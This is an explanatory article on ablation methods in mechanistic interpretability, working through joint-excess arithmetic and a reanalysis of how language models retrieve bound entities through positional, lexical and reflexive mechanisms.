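# Ablation studies in mechanistic explanations: removing one or two mechanisms to infer which drive behaviour

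## What is removed, what is measured and what is inferred

An ablation study tests an explanation by removing part of what it describes. The method is common in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies which internal computations produce a neural network's behaviour. Explanations in this field often list several mechanisms, or causal routes from input to output. Researchers remove one mechanism and measure how much of the behaviour is lost, then do the same with two removed together. They use the sizes of these losses to infer which mechanisms drive the behaviour.

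Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare ablation with lesion studies in neuroscience, where researchers assume that a brain region helps to produce a behaviour if the behaviour suffers after the region is damaged. This inference is less safe than it sounds, because a removal experiment measures a system with a part missing, while the claim people usually want to make is about the intact system.

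### Heads, the residual stream and two example tasks

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head gives weight to certain earlier positions and adds information from them to the current position's vector. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that appears often in this literature because it is small enough to study closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

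The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer attention away from him. Three name-mover heads in the late layers then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. (The circuit also contains backup heads, which start moving names only once someone knocks out the regular name movers.)

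*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models retrieve bound entities. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. A positional mechanism stores the position of Tim's pair, the fourth, and retrieves the item there. A lexical mechanism stores "Tim" and retrieves the item paired with that name. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer directly to "tea". All three give the same answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which of them the model used.

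To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions, which run the network on one input while replacing an internal activation with its value from another input. Their other input pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about what Ann loves. They took the residual-stream vector at the last token of that run and pasted it into the run about Tim, at the layer just before the network retrieves the answer. The pasted positional signal points to the second pair, which in the original list gives "jam". The lexical signal points to Ann, which gives "ale". The reflexive signal points to "pie". Because each mechanism leads to a different answer, the model's reply shows which one prevailed. In the middle of lists with twenty groups of entities, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the replies of gemma-2-2b-it,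 a small Google model.

### Removing a term and removing a component

Researchers use "ablating a mechanism" for two operations that have little in common physically.

One operation deletes a term from a causal model, a small, readable model with named variables that is meant to predict what the network does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote such a model for entity binding. Their formula has one term for each mechanism and predicts how the network will distribute probability over the candidate answers after an interchange intervention. Explanatory fit is how closely the formula's predictions match the network's real output, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical distributions). When the question asks for the last entity in a group, the complete formula scores 0.94, and the formula without the lexical term scores 0.75. Deleting the term doesn't change the network, so the 0.19 drop measures how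 much worse the formula describes it.

The other operation overwrites or disconnects a component, which is a part of the network itself, such as an attention head. In a separate experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the token the question is about ("medicine" in "Which box is the medicine in?") across six layers. The network's own accuracy fell from 98% to 37%.

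It's tempting to treat a loss of fit as a forecast of a loss of behaviour. There are several reasons to resist that.

A loss of fit depends on how the researchers wrote the rest of the formula. The positional term in the binding model is a bell curve, so it gives some weight to neighbouring positions. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the curve with a single spike, the average fit dropped from 0.95 to 0.85, although the formula still included all three mechanisms. The shape of one term can therefore matter about half as much as the presence of another. Different shapes would probably have given different drops.

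Removing a component also changes what later layers compute, because their input changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that heads interact through the residual stream and that downstream components compensate for missing ones. A small loss of behaviour may therefore mean that the removed component wasn't contributing, or that other components compensated for its absence.

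Matching a mechanism to a component is a separate hypothesis. The last-token vector in the binding experiments carries the positional, lexical and reflexive signals together, so wiping it would remove all three. A successful removal also provides little evidence about the mechanism's content. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation corresponds to a causal model with just three variables: the input, the output and a switch that records whether the part is missing. This model has no variable for the concept that the part supposedly carries, so it can support the claim that the network uses the concept but cannot explain how.

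Replacing a component's activation with one from another input can have a very different effect from deleting it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares interchange-style patching with setting components to zero in a network of 1.5 billion parameters. The two effect sizes differed on all five test cases, by between 0.224 and 0.852, and the paper treats the gap as a real difference between the operations rather than as measurement error. Five cases is a small sample, but the result matters for the binding model because Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted their formula to outputs under interchange interventions. A formula can match those outputs closely without predicting the effect of zeroing a head.

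Both kinds of evidence still have some value. If deleting a term and disabling a component both point to the same mechanism, the evidence that it drives the behaviour is fairly good, because the two tests tend to fail for different reasons.

### Single drops, joint drops and the joint excess

The arithmetic is the same whichever thing the researchers remove. The single drop of a mechanism is the loss of fit or performance when that mechanism goes and all the others stay. The joint drop is the loss when two or more go together. For a pair, the joint excess compares the two:

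joint excess of A and B = joint drop of A and B − single drop of A − single drop of B

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to pairs of network components, measuring loss by changes in the logits.

A toy system with two mechanisms, A and B, shows why joint removals are useful. The output is 1 when both are present and 0 when both are removed, but the way they combine can vary.

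| How A and B combine | Single drop of A | Single drop of B | Joint drop | Joint excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the system where either mechanism suffices, removing only A or only B changes nothing. Judged by these single removals, both mechanisms look idle, although together they are responsible for the entire output. In the system where both are needed, removing either one eliminates the entire output. Reading each single drop as a share of the credit would then give 100% to A and 100% to B, a total of 200%. The single drops sum to the joint drop, and so make sense as shares, only in the system where each mechanism adds half.

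The joint excess is positive when either mechanism can compensate for the loss of the other, negative when each depends on the other, and zero when their effects add.

Philosophers of causation use the term overdetermination for the either-suffices pattern, in which an effect has several causes, each enough by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that this redundancy is very common in neural networks, and cites as evidence that engineers can prune trained models heavily without much loss of performance. If so, any study that removes parts one at a time could realistically run into the problem in the toy system, where both mechanisms appear to have no effect.

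Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for three patterns in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with names borrowed from electronics: OR gates, where either input suffices; AND gates, where all are needed; and ADDER gates, where contributions sum. For each receiving component, they randomly cut one or two incoming connections, thirty times, and recorded the change in KL divergence, a measure of how far the output distribution moves. Cutting two connections did about as much damage as cutting one at AND gates, but far more at ADDER gates. At OR gates, a single cut did little.

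This confirms less than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues had already sorted the connections into gates by checking which ones mattered under removal. A single cut at an OR gate was therefore almost bound to have a small effect. Their findings about function seem more informative. OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates typically joined heads with different jobs, as one would expect if the labels reflect something real.

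Real systems usually fall between the cases in the table. In the attention-blocking experiment on entity binding, blocking the last token's attention to the query token lowered accuracy by 61 points, and blocking its attention to the token just after the query token lowered it by one point. Blocking both lowered accuracy by 90 points, to 8%, so the joint excess is 90 − 61 − 1 = 28 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues infer that the network copies some of the query signal to the following token and uses this copy when the direct route is blocked, which would explain why blocking the following token alone has so little effect.

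The terms for these patterns are not used consistently, so the measured effects are a safer guide than the labels. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), divides the joint effect of removing two heads by the sum of their single effects and labels pairs with a ratio below 1 "redundant". In the toy table, however, the ratio is below 1 when both mechanisms are needed and above 1 when they are substitutes. One pair in the sycophancy study has a joint effect of 0.004 and single effects that sum to 0.019. At least one of the two heads must then have a single effect of 0.0095 or more, so removing the other head as well undid some of the damage. These heads seem more likely to be working against each other than to be substitutes.

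### Three meanings of "drives behaviour"

Suppose the drops are in and someone asks which mechanism drives the behaviour. The question has at least three readings:

- Needed given the rest: how much does the system lose if this mechanism goes and everything else stays? This is the single drop.
- Sufficient alone: how much of the behaviour does this mechanism produce with the others gone?
- Largest average contribution: if one adds the mechanisms one by one, in every possible order, how much does this mechanism add on average when its turn comes? (This average is the Shapley value.)

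For mechanism A in the toy system, the answers are as follows.

| How A and B combine | Needed given the rest | Sufficient alone | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either mechanism is enough, removing A has no effect, and A alone produces the full behaviour. When both are needed, removing A eliminates the behaviour, and A alone produces none of it. A's average contribution is 0.5 in every row. This average divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show whether A is a spare, an indispensable link or an independent contributor.

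With only two mechanisms, the single drop, the output alone and the average contribution all rank them in the same order. A's single drop exceeds B's exactly when A alone does better than B alone, and the same holds for their average contributions. With three mechanisms, the rankings can differ. Suppose A always adds 0.3 to the output, and B and C are substitutes that add 0.7 if at least one of them is present. A's single drop is 0.3, while those of B and C are both 0. But B or C alone produces 0.7, and A alone produces only 0.3. The average contribution is 0.35 each for B and C and 0.3 for A. Researchers who reported only single removals would conclude that A is the main driver, although it ranks last on the other two measures.

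Hardly any part of a real network works alone, so researchers test sufficiency by restoring a part instead of isolating it. They run the network on a corrupted input, for example an IOI sentence with a changed name, and put back one activation from the clean run. According to Chen and colleagues, removing parts from a clean run finds AND and ADDER gates in full but can miss OR gates, while restoring parts into a corrupted run finds OR and ADDER gates but can miss AND gates. They note that most methods for finding circuits only remove parts. The resulting circuits will therefore tend to leave out parts that have a substitute.

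Kadem and Zheng trace part of the confusion to the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. They find this assumption in the criteria that interpretability researchers use to judge explanations. When it fails, they argue, importance comes from the interactions between components and is no longer a property of a single component. A component's importance can then be stated only by specifying which other components are present.

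## Building an explanation whose mechanisms can be removed

Researchers can delete a mechanism from an explanation only if the explanation has separable parts. The entity-binding formula does, but building it involved several choices, some of which affect how important each mechanism later appears.

### The task and its three mechanisms

Each prompt lists groups of entities in a fixed template and ends with a question, as in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The entity in the question ("pie") is the query, and the entity that answers it ("Ann") is the target. The target comes first in its group here, but would come last if the question were "What does Ann love?" Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote ten templates, nine of which have three entities per group. In the music task, for example, John performs rock music on the piano, and the question names two of these entities and asks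 for the third. No entity appears twice in a list, and the main experiments use lists of 20 groups.

The length of a list affects how language models retrieve entities from it. Feng and Steinhardt (2024), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models mark entities that belong together with vectors they called binding IDs. Later researchers came to think that models retrieve an entity through its group's position in the list, but the best evidence for this came from lists of only two or three groups. In their slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report that accuracy stays above 98% as the list grows while reliance on position drops, so something other than position must be supplying many of the right answers.

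They proposed the lexical and reflexive mechanisms to fill this gap, and wrote each of the three mechanisms as a tiny causal model. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as one in which a function sets the value of each variable, and an intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. Each model has a single variable between the prompt and the answer, which holds a position, a name or a pointer, depending on the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes these as alternative tags that a language model can use to find the same group.

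The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer because the network can't always find the answer by searching for the item named in the question. Attention in these models only runs backwards, from later tokens to earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can take in a copy of "Tim", so the network can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for "Tim". This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because "Tim" comes before "tea" and can't take in a copy of it. Instead, the network copies a pointer to "Tim" forward onto "tea" in the list. When "tea" comes up again in the question, the network picks up the pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the last token and follows it back to "Tim".

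If this account is right, the reflexive route needs an extra lookup that the lexical route doesn't, since the question already contains the name that a lexical search requires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the query token in the question to tokens in the list. When the target was first in its group, they blocked attention to the same word in the list and to the token just after it in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the target was second, they blocked attention to every entity in the list at every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. This large contrast makes the extra lookup quite believable.

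### Making the mechanisms disagree

Some pairs of prompts don't distinguish the three mechanisms. One example in the slides uses the original "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and the counterfactual "Joe loves tea, Ann loves pie", both followed by a question about what Ann loves. Ann is second in the counterfactual list, so a pasted positional signal should change the answer from "ale" to "jam". If the network still replies "ale", the cause is unclear. The lexical signal leads to "ale" because both questions are about Ann, but a patch that had no effect would give the same answer. The reflexive signal points to "pie", which the original list doesn't contain. This pair can confirm that the network uses position, but it provides almost no evidence about the other two mechanisms.

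The longer pair from the previous section solves this by shuffling the list and changing the question:

| Position | Original list | Counterfactual list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Ann has moved from first to second place, so her position and her name now lead to different foods in the original list. Her new food, pie, belongs to Pete in the original list, so a pointer to "pie" has a target in that list. A reply of "tea" means the patch changed nothing.

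Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe each such pair by three indices, one for each mechanism. Each index identifies the group in the original list that the mechanism selects after the patch. Here the positional index is 2, the lexical index is 1 and the reflexive index is 3. In a list of 20 groups, each index can range from 1 to 20.

A reply of "pie" could also mean that the pasted vector already contains the finished answer instead of a pointer to it, because pie is the correct answer to the counterfactual question. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food that isn't in the original list. A finished answer should still produce the reply "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. When they pasted in the vector from the layer just before retrieval, gemma-2-2b-it didn't reply with the missing entity. It relied on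 the positional signal instead, and its replies scattered around the position that this signal indicated.

Pasting in the vector from one layer later, after retrieval had taken place, made the network reply with the missing entity, even though it wasn't in the prompt. This rules out a general ban on naming absent entities. It doesn't quite rule out some process that filters them out during retrieval, because the later vector has already passed that stage.

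Gur-Arieh and colleagues closed most of this gap with another experiment, in which they kept the target in the original prompt and blocked the last token's attention to it. The network could no longer answer with the target when they used the vector from before retrieval, even though the target was still in the list. It still answered with the target when they used the vector from one layer later. So before retrieval the vector seems to hold a pointer, and the network still has to look up what the pointer refers to.

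### Combining causal models

None of the three small models describes the network well alone, so the next step is to combine them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took this idea from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025). Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, and examined how far the addition had progressed at each layer. The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, every model that described a particular intermediate step, such as adding X and Y before Z, was right for some interventions and wrong for others.

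An explanation that is right 70% of the time could be mostly correct or badly misleading. To address this, Pîslar and colleagues divided the inputs into groups and gave each group its own causal model. In their example of adding X, Y and Z, sums with X up to 3 go to a model that adds X and Y first, sums with X from 4 to 6 go to a model that adds Y and Z first, and the rest go to a model that adds all three numbers at once. For each input, one model is active and the variables of the others are blank.

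The model that adds everything at once is trivial, because it has no intermediate steps that an intervention could contradict. Assigning every input to it would give a perfect score without teaching us anything. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure both faithfulness, the share of interchange interventions whose results the model predicts correctly, and strength, the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial model. Their algorithm finds the largest set of inputs on which some model reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, assigns those inputs to that model, and repeats the search on the rest.

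On a second task, which involved Boolean logic, single models covered at most half of the inputs at perfect faithfulness, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. The interesting result is this increase in coverage rather than the faithfulness, since the algorithm selected the inputs to be faithful.

Unlike this scheme, the binding formula adds together three terms that are all active on every input. If each input had only one active model and the score were an average over inputs, deleting a model would affect only its own inputs. The losses from two deletions would then add up exactly, and the joint excess would always be zero. The binding formula's terms act together on each input, so one can partly make up for the loss of another, and the formula can show both backup and dependence between terms.

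### The formula and how it was fitted

To decide what each term should look like, Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the network's logits over many patched runs. They fixed the positional index at 6 and the reflexive index at 14, then moved the lexical index through the list. The lexical and reflexive signals showed up as sharp spikes on single entities, and the positional signal as a broad hump around position 6. They built these shapes into the formula. For the candidate answer in group i, it reads:

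score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref(i_R) · 1(i = i_R)

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the positional, lexical and reflexive indices. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on i_P. The expression 1(i = i_L) equals 1 for the group that the lexical mechanism selects and 0 for every other group (a "one-hot" term), and the reflexive term works the same way. The width of the bell curve depends on where in the list it sits:

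σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The positional term has one weight, w_pos, but the lexical and reflexive terms each have a separate weight for every position. For 20 groups that makes 44 learned numbers, counting α, β and γ.

In the four-group example, the formula puts "jam" at the peak of the bell curve. "Ale" gets the lexical weight for position 1, and "pie" gets the reflexive weight for position 3. Both also get a smaller amount from the bell curve, because they are one step from its centre. "Tea", two steps away, gets only the weight from the curve's tail. A softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities, then gives the predicted distribution over the four answers.

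A bell curve of this kind gets lower as it gets wider. Its peak is about 0.40 when σ = 1 and about 0.10 when σ = 4. A single weight can therefore represent a positional signal that is strong at the ends of the list and weak in the middle, as long as the signal is also blurrier where it is weaker. This holds when the target is second of three, where the fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

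Each term in the formula depends only on its own index, so the formula can't reproduce two interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. When the lexical and positional indices were close together, the lexical spike grew and the positional hump shrank. A nearby reflexive index suppressed the lexical spike. The formula still fits well, so these interactions probably don't matter much on average.

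The training data cover all 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) combinations of the three indices. For each combination, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interchange interventions, or 1.2 million in total. They converted the logits from each run into probabilities over the 20 candidate answers and averaged these over the 150 runs. The formula is therefore judged on how well it predicts 8,000 average distributions, not on variation between individual prompts.

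They used 5,600 of the combinations (70%) to learn the parameters, 1,200 for validation and 1,200 for testing. The training loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences of the predicted and actual distributions from their average. The reported score, Jensen–Shannon similarity (JSS), is 1 minus this divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms. The previous section used JSS to measure explanatory fit.

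On the music task, a guess that gives every candidate the same probability already has a JSS between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the target's position, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a formula explains half of the behaviour. The test set contains new combinations of familiar positions, so a high test score doesn't show that the learned weights carry over to other tasks or networks. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula on a second task and on qwen2.5-7b-it, a model from Alibaba, it scored between 0.92 and 0.95. So the same form of explanation works in those cases, although a differently built formula might do equally well.

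### How the shape of a term affects its apparent importance

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also fitted versions of the formula with other positional terms. One uses the single spike mentioned in the previous section. Another, which they call the oracle, uses the network's own average logits for each positional index, so it shows how well the formula could do with a near-ideal positional term. The table gives each version's score for the music task with the target first in its group. The gain is the improvement over the formula with no positional term.

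| Positional term | JSS, gemma-2-2b-it | Gain | JSS, qwen2.5-7b-it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Spike | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Bell curve | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Oracle | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.36 |

The positional mechanism looks about 50% more important in gemma-2-2b-it when its term is a bell curve instead of a spike, even though the network and the data are the same in every row. The bell curve is close to the best possible choice for that network. For qwen2.5-7b-it, it still falls 0.04 short of the oracle, so the gain measured with the bell curve understates the role of position by about that much.

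Such differences can change how mechanisms rank. Deleting the reflexive term from the full gemma formula lowers its score by 0.26, slightly less than the 0.28 drop from deleting the positional bell curve. If the researchers had represented position with a spike instead, the positional drop would have been only 0.19, and they might well have concluded that the reflexive mechanism mattered more.

The shape of the positional term also affects how much the other two mechanisms seem to contribute. In gemma-2-2b-it, again with the target first, the bell curve alone scores 0.69, and adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises the score by 0.26. A positional spike alone scores 0.42, and adding the same two terms raises the score to 0.86, an apparent contribution of 0.44.

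The lexical and reflexive terms probably add less than that 0.44. The spike scored alone puts all its probability on one entity, whereas the positional term in the full formula has a learned weight. A spike with a learned weight should do at least as well as the uniform guess, which scores 0.44 here, because its weight could shrink to zero. The lexical and reflexive terms would then add at most 0.42, and possibly much less. The gains in the table don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that shape matters.

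In general, deleting a term tests a mechanism only as the researchers modelled it, alongside their models of the other mechanisms. A badly modelled mechanism looks unimportant because the explanation loses little when its term is removed. A flexible term can also reproduce the effects of another mechanism, which then looks unimportant even if its own term is accurate.

If the researchers had fitted the formula to ordinary prompts, where all three indices are equal, any one term could have predicted the answer. Deleting the other two would not have worsened the fit, because the remaining term would have absorbed their role completely. The counterfactual data prevent this by varying the indices independently. The bell curve, for example, depends only on the positional index, so it can't account for answers that change with the reflexive index.

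The positional bell curve can spread its probability widely enough to cover some of the answers that the other mechanisms produce. When the target is second of three, the bell curve alone scores 0.84, against 0.57 for a uniform guess. Part of that score comes from accurately describing a blurry positional signal, and part probably comes from overlap with lexical and reflexive answers. Refitting after a deletion makes this worse, because the remaining terms can adjust to cover what is missing.

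Researchers can run into the same problem without fitting a formula. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) used the counterfactual design on 22 language models with lists of 20 entities and counted how often each mechanism determined the reply. Some of the models use RoPE, a standard method of encoding token positions, in the same way at every layer. The others are hybrids that change or omit it in some layers. Among replies that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism was the most common in every standard RoPE model, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in every hybrid. The positional share ranged from 22% in Gemma-4 2B to 65% in Qwen2.5 72B.

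But this count attributes a reply to position only when it matches the indicated group exactly. A reply that misses by one place is counted as "unknown", although Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that such near misses are typical of the positional mechanism. The shares for position are therefore probably too low, especially in networks with a blurry positional signal.

A controlled comparison by Enouen and Galhotra suggests that near misses do not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model. They compared two small networks with the same training settings and the same alternation of local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. One network used RoPE in every layer, and the other used it only in the local layers. Without RoPE in the global layers, positional replies fell from 19.4% to 10.0% and unknown replies from 31.9%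 to 20.0%, while lexical replies rose from 46.6% to 68.6%. Even if every unknown reply were a positional near miss, the positional total would still have fallen from 51.3% to 30.0%.

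## Reading the drops from one removal and from two

Gur-Arieh and colleagues deleted each term of the binding formula in turn, and then each pair of terms. The table gives their results for gemma-2-2b-it on the music task, with separate columns for questions about the first, second and third entity in a group. The scores are JSS values, so 1 means a perfect match.

| Formula | Target first | Target second | Target third |
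|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without lexical and reflexive | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without positional and reflexive | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Without positional and lexical | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing two of the formula's three terms leaves only one, so the double removals also show how well each mechanism performs alone.

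### Single drops in two networks

Each single drop is the full formula's score minus the score after one deletion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the deletions on a task about sports events and on qwen2.5-7b-it, which makes four settings. Each cell below lists the drops for a first, second and third target.

| Network and task | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it, music | 0.28 / 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.09 / 0.02 |
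| gemma-2-2b-it, sports | 0.27 / 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.01 / 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.11 / 0.03 |
| qwen2.5-7b-it, music | 0.32 / 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| qwen2.5-7b-it, sports | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.01 |

The positional drop is the largest in every case. The lexical drop grows as the target moves towards the end of its group, and the reflexive drop shrinks. One would expect this pattern if the network needs the reflexive pointer mainly for targets that come before the entity in the question.

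Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude from the deletions that an accurate causal model needs all three mechanisms, and that how much the network uses the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depends on where the target is. The scores support the second conclusion well. The first is true of a formula that has to cover all three kinds of question, but two terms are nearly enough for a first or a third target. Deleting the lexical term for a first target lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.94, and the real drop may be zero, since the confidence intervals on these scores can be almost 0.02 wide.

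Ranking the mechanisms by their average drop would hide this. Across the three targets in gemma's music task, the average drops are 0.28 for position, 0.12 for the reflexive mechanism and 0.08 for the lexical one. The lexical mechanism ranks last even though it matters far more than the reflexive one for the third target.

The two networks differ most in the reflexive drop for a first target, which is 0.26 in gemma and 0.08 in qwen on the music task. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because a uniform guess scores 0.55 for qwen and 0.44 for gemma. But as a share of the distance between the full formula and the uniform guess, the drop is still about half in gemma and about a fifth in qwen. A positional bell curve with no other terms also scores higher for a first target in qwen, at 0.86 against 0.69 in gemma. So qwen probably relies on the pointer less than gemma does.

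The order of the two weaker mechanisms also differs between the networks. On both tasks, the reflexive drop for a second target is larger than the lexical drop in gemma but smaller in qwen.

### Joint drops and an apparent backup

For position and the reflexive mechanism with a first target, the joint drop is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. Subtracting the single drops of 0.28 and 0.26 leaves a joint excess of 0.29. The same subtraction for every pair in gemma's music task gives these values, again for a first, second and third target:

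| Pair removed | Joint drop | Joint excess |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical and reflexive | 0.26 / 0.12 / 0.20 | −0.01 / −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Positional and reflexive | 0.83 / 0.69 / 0.46 | +0.29 / +0.32 / +0.17 |
| Positional and lexical | 0.40 / 0.55 / 0.74 | +0.11 / +0.22 / +0.28 |

A closer look at the scores doesn't support the face-value reading of these numbers. On that reading, the positional mechanism can compensate for the loss of either the lexical or the reflexive one, and each of them can compensate for the loss of the positional one, while the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contribute independently of each other. This reading is plausible because Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the two sharper signals help where the positional signal is blurry.

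The near-zero excess for the lexical and reflexive pair is the more robust of the two findings. It lies between −0.02 and 0 for all three targets in all four settings. Each excess combines four scores rounded to two decimals, so rounding alone could shift it by as much as 0.02.

Yet the design of the prompts makes this result likely. The lexical and reflexive signals point to different entities in 19 of the 20 index combinations, so deleting the lexical term mostly spoils the prediction for one entity, and deleting the reflexive term mostly spoils it for another. Because JSS is a sum with one contribution per candidate answer, the drop from deleting both terms is close to the sum of the separate drops. This reflects how the formula describes conflicting signals and does not establish whether the network could use one mechanism if it lost the other.

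### Scores below a uniform guess

The large positive values all involve formulas with only a lexical or only a reflexive term, and many of these formulas fit badly. Across the four settings, 22 of their 24 scores are below that of a uniform guess, which uses no information about the network. For a first target, the lexical term alone scores 0.12, while the uniform guess scores 0.44.

A fall in fit from 0.95 to 0.44 reflects lost information about the network, and at 0.44 the formula contains no information about it. A further fall to 0.12 must therefore come from the formula making confident predictions that are wrong.

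Someone whose explanation has lost two mechanisms could always use the uniform guess instead. If the fit can therefore fall no lower than the uniform guess's 0.44, the joint drop for position and the reflexive mechanism with a first target is 0.95 − 0.44 = 0.51. The joint excess is then 0.51 − 0.28 − 0.26 = −0.03, so the apparent backup relation disappears. The table applies the same floor to the other cases.

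| Pair and target | Joint excess as printed | With the uniform guess as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Positional and reflexive, first | +0.29 | −0.03 |
| Positional and reflexive, second | +0.32 | +0.02 |
| Positional and reflexive, third | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| Positional and lexical, first | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Positional and lexical, second | +0.22 | +0.06 |
| Positional and lexical, third | +0.28 | −0.01 |

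Replicating the result across settings does not rule out this artefact. For position and the reflexive mechanism with a first target, the printed excess is positive in all four settings, from 0.29 to 0.38. With the floor, it is between −0.03 and −0.01 in all four. A researcher could have cited the repeated positive values as strong confirmation, but the same artefact produces them in each setting.

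The corrected value of −0.03 also isn't evidence that the two mechanisms need each other. The joint drop can be at most 0.51, the distance from the full formula to the floor, and the two single drops already sum to 0.54. The joint excess therefore has to be negative, whatever the network does. The same limit applies to position and the lexical mechanism with a third target, where the single drops sum to 0.46 and the joint drop can be at most 0.45. So for the two most important mechanisms in each of these columns, the floor removes the evidence for a backup relation and also makes it impossible to find one.

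Two values stay clearly positive with the floor in place: 0.16 for position and the reflexive mechanism with a third target, and 0.11 for position and the lexical mechanism with a first target. In both cases, removing the other mechanism while position remains has little effect, so that mechanism may be a hidden backup. Whether it is depends on what happened to the remaining weights after the deletions.

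### Frozen and relearned weights

Researchers can delete a term from a fitted formula in two ways. They can freeze the other weights at the values learned for the full formula, and the loss of fit then shows how much that particular fitted formula depended on the term. Or they can fit the shorter formula from scratch, and the loss of fit then shows what the term adds beyond anything the remaining terms could do. On the training data, if refitting finds the best possible weights, the loss of fit is never larger than with frozen weights, because researchers could always keep the frozen weights when they refit.

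Freezing the weights can easily produce scores below a uniform guess. The softmax compares scores with one another, so the effect of each weight depends on the others. Suppose the network gives 4% of the probability to the lexical answer and 0.01% to an entity that no mechanism points to. The lexical weight then has to make its answer 400 times as likely as that entity. If the researchers delete the other two terms but keep this weight, the formula gives the lexical answer 400/(400 + 19), or about 95%, although the network gives it only 4%. A formula that puts all its probability on an answer to which the network gives 4% has a JSS of 0.12, which happens to be the reported score for the lexical term alone with a first target.

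Relearning should prevent this. The lexical term has a free weight for every position, so training could set all of them to zero and recover the uniform guess. Since training in effect maximised JSS, a properly relearned lexical formula should score about 0.44 or better for a first target.

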